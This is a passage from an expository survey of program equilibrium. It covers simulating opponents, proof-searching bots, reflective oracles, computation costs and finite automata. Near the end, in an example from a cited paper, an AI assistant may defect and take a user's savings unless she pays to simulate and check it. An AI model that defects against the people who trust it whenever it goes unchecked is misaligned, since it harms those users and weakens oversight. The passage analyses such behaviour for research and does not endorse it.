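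This condition is necessary. It is also sufficient if every deviation costs the deviator at least some fixed positive multiple of *q*, so the two results describe the same set except at its edge. (The paper's formula subtracts this margin from the deviator's payoff instead of adding it, but then every feasible payoff would qualify.)

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects with probability *q* gets 2 − 2*q*, so mutual cooperation easily meets the condition. The game has additively separable payoffs, and Cooper and colleagues' folk theorem for such games covers every point in the four-sided region where both players get more than 0. The theorem also covers the game with fines. There, player 1 fines whoever defected first, and universal cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is below 1/6.

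### Looking twice

Simulationist programs can sometimes do better without the common scheme of steps. In another trust game from Cooper and colleagues, player 1 can keep $3, for payoffs of (3, 0), or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then be fair and return $4, for payoffs of (4, 2), or be greedy and return nothing, for payoffs of (0, 6).

Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's program once and sends the money if it was fair. If player 2 is greedy with probability *q*, player 2 earns (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*), which is 2.25 at *q* = 1/4. Player 2 therefore deviates. If player 1 runs the program twice with independent random numbers and sends the money only if it was fair both times, player 2 earns

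(1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*) = 2 − 6*q*² + 4*q*³,

which is never more than 2. Fairness is then an equilibrium. Player 2 can submit a program that is always fair and runs nobody, so repeated sampling causes no endless chain.

This extra freedom does not help the pirates. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulationist programs without a shared sequence cannot support universal cooperation, provided that the programs cannot threaten to run forever. The proof uses the depth of each program's longest chain of nested runs. Each run has a smaller depth than the program that started it, so if a player changes behaviour only at depth t or more, the others can notice only at depth t + 1 or more.

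1. Let t be the largest depth that pirate 1's program reaches or exceeds with probability at least 3/4, and let *p* be that probability. Pirate 1 defects whenever the depth is at least t. If the others punish by defecting, pirate 1 still gets at least 14*p*, which is at least 10.5. They must therefore hire lawyers.
2. Lawyers work only if both of the others hire one. Let *b* be the probability that pirate 2's program reaches depth t + 1. Even if pirate 3 always notices, pirate 1 gains 4*p*(1 − *b*) − *b*. This is positive unless *b* is at least 4*p*/(4*p* + 1), which is at least 3/4.
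3. Now let pirate 2 defect at depth t + 1 or more. By the same reasoning, pirate 1's program must reach depth t + 2 with probability at least 3/4. But t was the largest depth for which this holds, so some pirate always gains by deviating.

Tennenholtz's language supports universal cooperation because his programs detect any changed file with certainty and can all punish at once. Running the opponent therefore cannot replace comparing texts in some games. Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which payoffs simulationist programs can reach without a shared sequence.

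### When a simulator meets a proof searcher

A player who submits an ε-grounded FairBot may face an opponent that searches for proofs. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proves that the two approaches work together. Against DUPOC, the argument has three steps:

1. If DUPOC cooperates, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, because it either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC.
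2. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, DUPOC cooperates, by definition, and so the ε-grounded FairBot does too.
3. Step 2 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, so the ε-grounded FairBot provably cooperates. DUPOC finds the proof and cooperates as well.

CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. It doesn't need Löb's theorem here, because step 1 already proves that implication.

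PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but an ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore relaxes the requirement to a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, the two programs cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates only with probability ε. With ε = 0.1, both programs earn 2 if θ = 0.9, but if θ = 0.95, PrudentBot earns 0.3 on average and FairBot −0.1.

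For ε up to 2/3 and θ up to 1 − ε, any two of these four programs cooperate and form an equilibrium. Players therefore don't need to agree on a method, though a PrudentBot's author still has to guess how large an ε to tolerate.

Oesterheld sets aside limits on proof length. With a limit of k symbols, the argument for DUPOC still holds for large k, because the bounded version of Löb's theorem can replace the original in step 3. The simulator may even be easier for PrudentBot to check than another proof searcher, because PrudentBot does not have to prove that a search fails. A short proof shows that the ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε.

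## Agents with a reflective oracle

An ε-grounded FairBot sees one simulated action of its opponent, and a program that searches for proofs may find none. A better-informed program would know how likely its opponent is to cooperate, even if the opponent randomises and knows just as much about the program. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, described a hypothetical device that makes this possible. (The worked numbers and derivations here come from no cited paper, except where a source is named.)

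### Why a halting oracle is not enough

A halting oracle correctly answers whether any ordinary program halts, so a player who has one can predict any ordinary opponent. It does not help when both players have one because, as the Future of Humanity Institute explains, the second player could use its oracle to work out what the first predicts and do the opposite.

More powerful oracles run into the same problem if their answers are deterministic. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes how, for any deterministic oracle, machines with that oracle can't compute the best predictor of everything they can generate. Machines with a stronger oracle can compute that predictor, but the stronger oracle also enlarges the set of things to predict.

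### What the oracle answers

A probabilistic oracle machine is a Turing machine with two extra instructions. It can toss a coin that lands heads with any rational probability, and it can put a query to an oracle O, which answers 0 or 1. The query (M, *p*) asks whether machine M, running with the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability above *p*. Let *q* be the true probability that M outputs 1. O is reflective if, for every machine M that halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1,

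- O answers 1 whenever *q* > *p*;
- O answers 0 whenever *q* < *p*;
- O may answer either way, or randomise, when *q* = *p*.

Each call to the oracle uses fresh randomness. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let 1 stand for cooperation.

A program can estimate *q* by asking the oracle whether *q* is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and continuing to halve the range. Ten queries locate *q* to within about 0.001. If a tested value equals *q*, the oracle's answer may be random, but the search still converges to *q*. No finite number of queries can establish that *q* is exactly 1/2.

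Fallenstein and colleagues also cover machines that may never halt. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise never halts. The oracle behaves as if M output 1 with some fixed probability *q* between 0.5 and 0.8. A program game could use that number to choose an action for a program that never halts, instead of adding a separate rule.

### Doing the opposite of the prediction

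Let L be a machine that queries the oracle with (L, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle must randomise. Suppose it answers 1 with probability *x*, so that L outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*. If *x* were below 1/2, L would output 1 more than half the time, and the oracle would have to answer 1 every time. If *x* were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time. Both cases are contradictory, so *x* = 1/2, and L outputs 1 half the time.

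If L queries the oracle with a threshold of 1/3 instead, the same reasoning gives *x* = 2/3, and L outputs 1 with probability 1/3. In both versions, L can determine the probability of its own output but cannot predict the oracle's next answer.

The proof that reflective oracles exist applies this idea to all machines at once. Take two infinite tables. The first lists, for each query, the probability that the oracle answers 1. The second lists, for each machine in each state it can be in, the probability that it ends up outputting 1. A pair of tables can be updated as follows:

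1. In the first table, the entry for (M, *p*) becomes 1 if M's entry in the second table is above *p* and 0 if it is below *p*. If the two are equal, the new entry can be any number from 0 to 1.
2. In the second table, a machine's entry becomes the average of the entries for the states it could be in one step later. The weights are the probabilities of the coin toss or of the oracle's answer. A machine that has halted gets its own output, 1 or 0.

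If a pair of tables is one of its own possible updates, the first table describes a reflective oracle. Ky Fan's infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists. The theorem requires the possible updates of each pair to form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two updates is also an update. If the oracle had to answer 0 or 1 with certainty, this condition would fail at *q* = *p*, because the set would contain 0 and 1 but nothing in between.

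### Agents that maximise their payoff

A player might want to choose the action with the higher expected payoff against a given opponent. Running the opponent could start an endless regress, but the player can ask the oracle about a comparison machine, E. Rescale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let *u*₁ and *u*₀ be the player's payoffs from cooperating and from defecting against the opponent's program. E outputs 1 with probability

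(*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1)/2,

which on average is above 1/2 exactly when cooperating has the higher expected payoff. The player submits a program that puts the query (E, 1/2) to the oracle and plays the answer. Both players can do this, because each program makes one oracle call and stops.

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, adding 1 to each payoff and dividing by 4 puts them in the required range. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1, or 1/4 after rescaling, whatever the opponent does. E therefore outputs 1 with probability (1 − 1/4)/2 = 3/8. This is below 1/2, so every reflective oracle answers 0 and the program defects. Two of these agents playing each other get 0 each, although each can predict the other perfectly.

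They defect because E holds the opponent's behaviour fixed while comparing the two actions, so the comparison leaves out how the opponent would respond to a different program. Fallenstein and colleagues take this approach from causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it would cause.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents play a Nash equilibrium of the base game exactly when the oracle is reflective on the queries they make. In Matching Pennies, both comparison machines output 1 with probability 1/2, and the oracle's random answers replace the players' coin tosses. The agents need no special rule for other players, because each treats its opponent as an ordinary part of its environment. Fallenstein and colleagues present this as a foundation for classical game theory, which usually starts from a list of players.

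If the base game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play. The Battle of the Sexes has three:

| Equilibrium | Player 1's chance of opera | Player 2's chance of opera | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose the opera | 1 | 1 | 2, 1 |
| Both choose football | 0 | 0 | 1, 2 |
| Both randomise | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3, 2/3 |

Each row is produced by some reflective oracle. One can fix the oracle's answers to the two comparison queries so that they match the chosen equilibrium, and a stronger form of the existence theorem then guarantees that consistent answers exist for all other queries. The players still face the problem of choosing among equilibria, now in the form of choosing an oracle.

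Conversely, any method for finding Nash equilibria can produce a small part of a reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues take a finite set of *n* queries about machines that each call the oracle at most *B* times, and only on queries in the set. They construct an ordinary game with *n*(2*B* + 1) players whose Nash equilibria give consistent answers to all the queries. For two queries about machines that call the oracle at most once, the game has six players.

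But a Nash equilibrium in actions need not be a program equilibrium, as the match between CliqueBot and DefectBot showed. Suppose the oracle leads both maximisers to choose the opera, and player 2 switches to a program that always chooses football. Player 1's maximiser predicts this and chooses football too, so player 2 earns 2 instead of 1. At each of the other two equilibria, player 1 gains in the same way by switching to a program that always chooses the opera. Two maximisers are therefore never a program equilibrium in the Battle of the Sexes, whichever oracle they use. They are a program equilibrium in the running game, because there they behave like two DefectBots.

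### Conditional cooperation with three outcomes

A program that tries to cooperate can use the same oracle. Suppose T cooperates if the oracle reports that the opponent's probability of cooperating with T is above 1/2, and defects otherwise. When T plays against a copy of itself, three outcomes are consistent.

| Chance that each copy cooperates | Oracle's answer | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
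| 1/2 | 1 or 0, each half the time | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any other chance would force the oracle to answer 0 or 1 with certainty, and the copies would then not cooperate with that chance.

T resembles FairBot in that both cooperate if they predict cooperation. When two FairBots play each other, this is enough, by Löb's theorem, for each to find a proof that the other cooperates. But a reflective oracle only has to be consistent, and "both defect" is as consistent as "both cooperate". Players who submit T therefore can't predict the outcome without knowing the oracle.

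T is also easy to exploit. If a program cooperates with probability 0.51 against every opponent, T always cooperates with it, and the program earns 3 − 0.51 = 2.49. So two copies of T are not a program equilibrium, even with an oracle that makes them cooperate. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduces the opponent's possible gain to about 0.01. A threshold of 1 removes the gain, but then T is not guaranteed to cooperate even with a program that always cooperates, because *q* equals *p* and the oracle may answer 0.

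These difficulties disappear if the program responds gradually to *q*, the opponent's chance of cooperating, for example by cooperating with probability (1 + *q*)/2. To do this exactly, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates if the number is below (1 + *q*)/2. It queries the oracle to narrow down *q* until the comparison is settled, which takes finitely many queries with probability 1.

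When two of these programs meet, their chances of cooperating, *x* and *y*, satisfy *x* = (1 + *y*)/2 and *y* = (1 + *x*)/2. The only solution is *x* = *y* = 1, so every reflective oracle makes them cooperate. Any opponent earns

3(1 + *q*)/2 − *q* = 3/2 + *q*/2,

which is highest, at 2, when it always cooperates. Two such programs are therefore an equilibrium. An ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 1/2 gives its opponent the same payoff, and both programs lose 0.5 on average to DefectBot. The oracle version starts no chain of nested runs, and its opponent has no simulation to detect.

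The method also works when the players agree to cooperate with different probabilities, *a* for player 1 and *b* for player 2. Player 1's program cooperates with probability *a*, reduced by half of any amount by which player 2's probability of cooperating falls short of *b*, but never below 0. Player 2's program does the same with *a* and *b* swapped. By the one-third rule, this reduction is large enough to deter a shortfall. Because each program's reduction is only half of the other's shortfall, the agreed probabilities are the only consistent outcome.

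Such pairs are equilibria throughout the four-sided region of payoffs. They are also robust, since the programs depend only on how likely the opponent is to cooperate. The players still have to agree on *a* and *b*.

### Approximating the oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) proved in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that at least one is limit-computable. For each query, a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to this oracle's probability of answering 1, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is.

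Their program numbers all the queries, then searches through partial tables of answers. A level-*k* table lists answers to the first *k* queries, each a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ.

1. The program tests a table by running the machines in its queries for at most *k* steps. A machine that asks about a query outside the table stops without an output.
2. It rejects the table if a machine already outputs 1 with probability above *p* and the table's answer is not 1. It applies the matching test to 0.
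3. If the table passes, the program extends it to level *k* + 1, keeping the old answers nearly the same. If no extension passes, it goes back and tries a different table.

The search never gets stuck, because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded answers pass the test at every level. Each level has only finitely many tables, so the program changes its choice of table at each level only finitely often. This proof gives no useful bound on how long the answers take to settle.

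Leike and colleagues prove that no machine can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle, even though such an oracle reports on every machine's output. If one could, a machine with the limit-computable oracle could work out the oracle's answer about itself and then do the opposite, and no randomness would prevent the contradiction.

Some reflective oracles do contain such information. For a machine that never halts, the oracle may treat *q* as any number. It could set *q* to 1 if the machine's input is a program that halts, and to 0 otherwise. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use this freedom in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* to show that not all reflective oracles are limit-computable.

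### Learning an opponent's strategy

Players who cannot read each other's code may still learn from repeated play. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who choose best replies to their beliefs come close to a Nash equilibrium of a repeated game, provided each gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. This condition, which they called a grain of truth, is hard to guarantee because a best reply to beliefs about a set of strategies often lies outside the set.

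Leike and colleagues give an example of a set of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until some fixed round or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent is using, the set contains a best reply. If tit for tat is added to the set, this is no longer true.

Reflective oracles give a much larger set, which contains every strategy that a machine can play using a given oracle, including all computable strategies. It also contains best replies to beliefs about the set, because a machine can find them with the comparison method described above.

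Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that the 2016 paper's formulation and proof of a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem were not fully correct. They construct a strategy that gives positive weight to every strategy in the set, and show that players who use it as their belief about one another come close to equilibrium in any computable repeated game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, patient players could end up cooperating or defecting, and the theorem does not determine which.

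If the players do not know the game, playing best replies to their beliefs may not lead them to an equilibrium. In an example by Leike and colleagues, two players repeatedly play Matching Pennies without knowing it. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always shows heads. Each believes that deviating from this pattern will probably lead to zero reward forever, so neither experiments, and player 2 keeps winning only a third of the rounds.

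Thompson sampling avoids this problem. Each player draws one hypothesis at random from their current beliefs, plays the strategy that would be best if it were true for a while, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players do this, the probability that each is playing almost a best reply approaches 1 over time.

Nachbar's impossibility result, one of two that seem to conflict with these findings, does not apply to the oracle set. It requires, roughly, that every randomised strategy in the set has a deterministic counterpart that always picks an action the randomised one might pick. But the oracle set contains a strategy that, in round *t*, queries the oracle for what machine number *t* would do and then does the opposite, so every deterministic machine on the list fails to match it in some round.

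Foster and Young add small random amounts to the payoffs. In Matching Pennies, this almost always breaks the exact tie that makes players willing to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set does not allow perturbations by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can influence beliefs enough to restore exact ties. Their theorem therefore does not cover payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range.

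Later work has varied the construction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) introduces an oracle that directly supplies predictions to agents whose possible environments contain other agents with the same oracle. Kusum constructs a predictor whose forecasts let a machine compute every hypothesis that the reflective oracle makes available.

Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players share one oracle, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture. In a program game, the organisers could supply a shared oracle as part of the language. Without one, two maximisers in the Battle of the Sexes could fail to meet, because player 1's oracle might select the opera and player 2's football. Likewise, one copy of T could cooperate and earn −1 while another defects and earns 3. Two programs that respond gradually, cooperating with probability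 (1 + *q*)/2, would still cooperate, because every reflective oracle gives them the same answer.

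## When computation costs something

A reflective oracle answers at no charge, and none of the languages so far reduced a player's payoff because a program ran for a long time. If computation costs its owner something, a player may prefer a cheaper program that gets the same response from the opponent. (The worked numbers and derivations here come from no cited paper, except where a source is named.)

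### Payoffs that shrink with time

Complexity theory usually sets a hard limit on running time, so a computation that takes an hour may succeed while one that takes 61 minutes fails. In a 2008 blog post, *Discounted Time*, Lance Fortnow pointed out that people's satisfaction doesn't drop so suddenly, and he borrowed the idea of discounting from economics. If each step of computation removes a fraction δ of the remaining payoff, a payoff of *u* is worth *u*(1 − δ)ᵗ after *t* steps. Fortnow suggested a δ of about 10⁻¹², so a program that runs for a trillion steps keeps about 37% of its payoff.

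In 2009 Fortnow applied this idea to program games, using the same δ for both players. Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) report in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* that this gave him a broader range of program equilibria. Their model covers games in which players choose programs that cannot read one another. A program that never halts earns 0 in that model because its payoff keeps shrinking as it runs, so a language can allow loops without a check that programs halt.

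Fortnow and Santhanam consider only positive payoffs, since a player who expects a loss would gain by delaying it. To apply discounting to the running Prisoner's Dilemma, we can add 2 to every payoff, so that mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and mutual defection gives each 2. If two CliqueBots take *t* steps to compare their texts, each gets 4(1 − δ)ᵗ. A player who switches to another program gets at most 2, so the pair is an equilibrium if *t* is at most about 0.69/δ, which is 690 billion steps when δ is 10⁻¹².

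General programs can also punish more harshly than Tennenholtz's loop-free ones. The following construction illustrates this, though it does not come from Fortnow's paper. Suppose programs are deterministic, but players may choose at random which program to submit. Both players submit a file that works as follows:

1. It compares the opponent's file with the agreed one. If they match, it plays the agreed action.
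2. If they differ, it runs the opponent's program on its own text for up to *T* steps.
3. If this produces an action, it plays the reply that is worst for the opponent. Otherwise it plays any action.

A deviator whose program finishes within *T* steps gets at most *m*, the payoff a player can guarantee when the opponent sees the player's action before replying. A slower program might escape the punishment, but it earns at most *M*(1 − δ)ᵀ, where *M* is the highest payoff in the game. This is no more than *m* if *T* is at least ln(*M*/*m*)/δ. The files can therefore support any agreed payoffs above *m* if δ is small enough. No equilibrium can give a player much less than *m*, because the player can earn at least *m*(1 − δ) with a constant program that halts after one step.

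In Matching Pennies with 2 added to each payoff, the winner gets 3 and the loser gets 1. Tennenholtz's theorem guarantees each player 2, because a program can toss a coin while it runs. Here the floor *m* is 1, because programs are deterministic and the punisher can run the deviator's file to learn its move. If programs could toss private coins, the floor would be 2. In the running game, the floor is the payoff from mutual defection with or without private coins, so the harsher punishment makes no difference.

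Punishing a slow deviator in this version of Matching Pennies can take 1.1/δ steps and reduce the punisher's payoff by two thirds. The threat still works in a Nash equilibrium because nobody deviates, so the punisher never has to carry it out. Players with faster computers are harder to threaten. In an example from Fortnow and Santhanam, each player's payoff halves with every second of delay, but one player's computer performs 10⁶ operations a second and the other's performs 10¹². The slower computer would need about 18 days to run the faster player's program up to the limit.

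### A price for each proof search

A fixed price makes the effect on individual programs easier to see. Suppose each proof search costs its owner *c*, comparing two texts costs *r*, and constant programs are free. FairBot makes one search and PrudentBot makes two. With the original payoffs of the running game, the row player earns:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | CliqueBot |
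|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2 − *c* | −*c* | 2 − *c* | 2 − *c* | −*c* |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 − 2*c* | −2*c* | 2 − 2*c* | 2 − 2*c* | −2*c* |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 − *r* | −*r* | −*r* | −*r* | 2 − *r* |

Two FairBots are no longer an equilibrium, because a player who switches to CooperateBot still gets the opponent's cooperation and saves *c*. Against PrudentBot, the same switch loses the opponent's cooperation, because PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. But Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to cooperate with FairBot, which runs one search instead of PrudentBot's two. When both players use PrudentBot, either can therefore save *c* by switching to FairBot.

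For small *c*, FairBot is the best reply to PrudentBot, CooperateBot is the best reply to FairBot, and DefectBot is the best reply to both CooperateBot and itself. So among these four programs, mutual defection is the only equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. A player running it against a copy earns 2 − *r*, while a player who switches to any other program earns at most 0, because the opponent's CliqueBot defects. Two CliqueBots are therefore an equilibrium when *r* is below 2. Neither player can drop the comparison and keep the opponent's cooperation, because dropping it changes the program's text.

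### Replacing reasoning with a stored answer

A more demanding behavioural test would not solve the problem in a language that also allows text comparison. Let X be a program that cooperates with its own copy after a computation costing *s*, and suppose X acts the same way against any two opponents that behave alike. Let Y be a program that cooperates at once if the opponent's text is exactly X, and otherwise runs X. Y takes the same action as X against every opponent, so X cooperates with Y. Against X, Y's owner bears the cost *r* of comparing texts instead of *s*, so switching from X to Y is profitable whenever *r* is less than *s*.

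This applies to FairBot and PrudentBot, because Peano Arithmetic can prove that each behaves like its version of Y. CliqueBot is unaffected because it reacts to the change in text. The feature that lets FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with unfamiliar programs also lets an opponent submit an imitation that uses less computation.

Fortnow and Santhanam describe a similar shortcut in a game where Alice sends Bob a number and he tries to factor it. Bob's program can store a table of the numbers Alice might send and their factors. Looking up an answer is fast, but the table grows exponentially as δ shrinks. They conclude that a model should also account for the cost of hardware. By contrast, the imitation Y needs only one stored answer, so it is barely longer than X.

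A small penalty for computation also matters in the library of programs from Duclaux and colleagues, where it eliminates every fully cooperative equilibrium. Each of these equilibria uses DUPOC, sometimes mixed with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. CooperateBot earns 2 against all three programs. If DUPOC's search reduces its payoff at all, DUPOC earns less than 2, so a player gains by replacing it with CooperateBot.

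### Cooperation in mixtures

If players randomise over programs, some of them can keep paying for proof searches. Suppose first that only CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot are available. There is an equilibrium in which each player chooses

- DefectBot with probability *c*,
- CooperateBot with probability 2/3 − *c*,
- FairBot with probability 1/3.

FairBot does better than CooperateBot only against DefectBot, where it avoids a loss of 1. Its search lowers its payoff by *c*, so the two programs earn the same exactly when the chance of meeting a DefectBot is *c*. With *c* = 0.06, DefectBot has a share of 6%, and every program earns 1.82.

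Adding PrudentBot upsets this mixture, because PrudentBot earns 3 − 2*c* against the many CooperateBots. For *c* up to 1/2, a different equilibrium uses CooperateBot with probability *c*, PrudentBot with probability *c*/3, and FairBot the rest of the time. Its shares follow from two comparisons:

- Switching from FairBot to CooperateBot saves *c* but loses 3 against PrudentBot, so PrudentBot's share must be *c*/3.
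- Switching from FairBot to PrudentBot costs *c* but gains 1 against CooperateBot, so CooperateBot's share must be *c*.

With *c* = 0.06, the mixture is 6% CooperateBot, 2% PrudentBot and 92% FairBot. Each player earns 1.94, and both cooperate in more than 99% of matches.

This result still depends on the language. A program could defect against the exact texts of CooperateBot and DefectBot and cooperate with everyone else. FairBot and PrudentBot both cooperate with this program, so it earns 2 + *c* − *r* against the mixture, where *r* is the cost of reading the text. If *r* is less than 2*c*, this is more than the equilibrium payoff of 2 − *c*, so the mixture is no longer an equilibrium.

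### How small a cost can matter

A player who ignores gains as small as *c* has no reason to switch when both players use FairBot. Two FairBots therefore form an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by switching. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, justify such equilibria by the effort of switching. For example, a recommended program may be free on a website, while any alternative has to be written. Two FairBots are an equilibrium again if writing CooperateBot takes more effort than the search it avoids, but this seems unlikely because CooperateBot is so simple.

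Fortnow and Santhanam study what happens as the discount rate δ on computation time falls towards zero. In their uniform equilibrium, any gain from switching to a fixed alternative must vanish in the limit. Two DUPOCs with a fixed proof limit meet this condition if we apply it to program games. Their running time is fixed, so their payoffs approach the undiscounted payoff from mutual cooperation as δ shrinks, and no opponent can earn more than that.

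Costs can also be lexicographic, so that players care about complexity only when two programs give the same payoff. With even this cost, which seems the mildest possible, two FairBots are no longer in equilibrium, because CooperateBot is simpler and also earns 2. Two PrudentBots are not in equilibrium either, because FairBot is simpler and earns the same payoff against PrudentBot. Two CliqueBots remain in equilibrium because a player who changes the program's text lowers their own payoff from 2 to at most 0.

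Lexicographic costs also rule out the mixtures above, and so rule out the almost fully cooperative equilibrium that a tiny positive cost allows. A player can randomise between two programs only if they have the same payoff and the same complexity, but FairBot, PrudentBot and the constant programs make different numbers of searches.

By contrast, if computation reduces a player's payoff only beyond some limit, and DUPOC's search stays within it, two DUPOCs are an equilibrium for the same reason as before. Trying the known cooperative proof first helps DUPOC stay within the limit, since an exhaustive search could exceed almost any limit.

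### Machines with few states

Economists met the same problem in repeated games. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) let players choose finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each player wants the highest average payoff and, among automata that achieve it, prefers one with the fewest states.

Tit for tat needs a finite automaton with two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. When two copies meet, they cooperate forever and never use the second state. A player can drop it and earn the same average payoff with a simpler machine that always cooperates. The opponent can then profit from always defecting. Rubinstein showed that cooperation cannot be the outcome if each player's choice of machine must be optimal at every stage of the game.

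Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which players choose their machines once. Cooperation is then possible if the machines use their punishment state during play. Suppose a machine starts by defecting, switches to cooperation if the opponent also defects, and switches back whenever the opponent defects while the machine is cooperating. Two copies defect once and then cooperate forever, for an average of 2 in the running game. Against this machine, always cooperating averages −1 and always defecting averages 3/2, so neither player can save a state without losing payoff. After the opening round, however, each player would like to discard the defecting state, so the pair fails Rubinstein's stricter condition.

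The cost of states still shrinks the set of equilibrium payoffs. For symmetric games with two actions per player, lexicographic costs and long-run average payoffs, Rubinstein and Abreu prove that every equilibrium payoff lies on one of the two diagonals of the payoff table. In the running game, the players' payoffs must therefore be equal or add up to 2. Tennenholtz's programs can support a payoff of 1/2 for player 1 and 5/2 for player 2, which is on neither diagonal.

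Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, found that the full folk theorem holds again if memory has a positive cost and players can randomise over automata. The FairBot mixtures similarly need both a positive cost and randomisation.

### Games that lose their equilibrium

Halpern and Pass study a more general model in which players choose Turing machines. A player's payoff can depend on the complexity of every player's machine, and complexity can stand for running time, memory, program length or the effort of switching. The machines do not read one another's code, so this is not a program game.

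Computation costs can leave a game with no equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a deterministic strategy costs 1 and a randomised one costs 2. Against any randomising opponent, a player does better by playing the move that beats the opponent's most likely move and saving the extra cost of randomising. So nobody randomises in equilibrium, but rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium without randomisation.

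A free allowance does not solve this problem. Suppose the first 10,000 steps are free and players randomise by tossing fair coins. With at most n tosses, every probability is a multiple of 1/2ⁿ, so no program can play each move with probability exactly 1/3 in the free time. A deterministic best reply is always quick to compute, so there is again no equilibrium. Players can get very close to 1/3, though, by tossing coins up to the limit and playing rock if they are still undecided. Halpern and Pass also prove that an equilibrium always exists if randomising is free, under technical conditions such as a finite set of underlying machines.

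Computation costs can also help players cooperate. Halpern and Pass consider a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a known number of times, with each round worth less than the one before. Without costs, defection in every round is the only equilibrium. The best reply to tit for tat is to copy it until the last round and then defect, but this requires keeping count of the rounds. Defecting in the last round gains 2 before discounting, which is only about 0.01 in a 50-round game with a discount factor of 0.9 per round. If the memory needed to count costs at least that much, it is an equilibrium for both players to play tit for tat.

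Here tit for tat counts as a machine without memory because it receives the opponent's last move as input. In Rubinstein's automata, the same strategy needs two states, and the cost of states undermines cooperation. Whether cooperation survives therefore depends on how one measures complexity. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that suitable costs can make almost any computable strategy optimal, so such an explanation is only as convincing as its cost assumptions. They also assume that players know each machine's cost and can find the best one at no cost.

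### Paying to look at an opponent

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) let one player pay to simulate the other and learn which action they will take. The simulating player then chooses a best reply. This resembles a program game in which only one player can read the other's code and must pay to do so.

In their main example, Alice is deciding whether to entrust $100,000 to an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Without simulation, Alice walks away because Bobble would probably defect.

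Now Bobble shares code that lets Alice simulate the assistant for $7,000. Alice would waste money by always simulating if Bobble always cooperated, but Bobble would defect if she never simulated. In the cooperative equilibrium, Bobble defects with probability 7%, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking.

- Alice earns $16,250 on average either way. Trusting blindly earns 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000, and simulating earns 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000.
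- Bobble earns $25,000 by cooperating. Defecting succeeds only when Alice does not check, and earns $150,000 × 1/6, which is the same amount.

When simulation is cheaper, Bobble defects less often, but Alice simulates at the same rate. That rate, 5/6, keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble's payoffs do not depend on her cost. At $1,000 per simulation, Bobble defects with probability 1%. Above $20,000, the cooperative equilibrium disappears because Alice would earn more by walking away. The equilibrium in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks away also exists at $7,000 per simulation, so simulation makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

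Kovařík and colleagues prove that this benefit extends to games in which lack of trust is the only obstacle, meaning that both players would do better if the simulated player could commit to an action in advance than in any equilibrium of the original game. If the cost of simulation is low enough, and ties between the simulator's best replies do not affect the simulated player's payoff, such a game has an equilibrium with some simulation in which both players do better than in any original equilibrium.

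The running Prisoner's Dilemma does not meet this condition. Defection is the simulator's best reply to either action, so the simulator would defect whatever the result of the simulation. An ε-grounded FairBot can sustain cooperation because its owner submits a program that copies the simulated action, even though defecting would give a higher payoff once that action is known.

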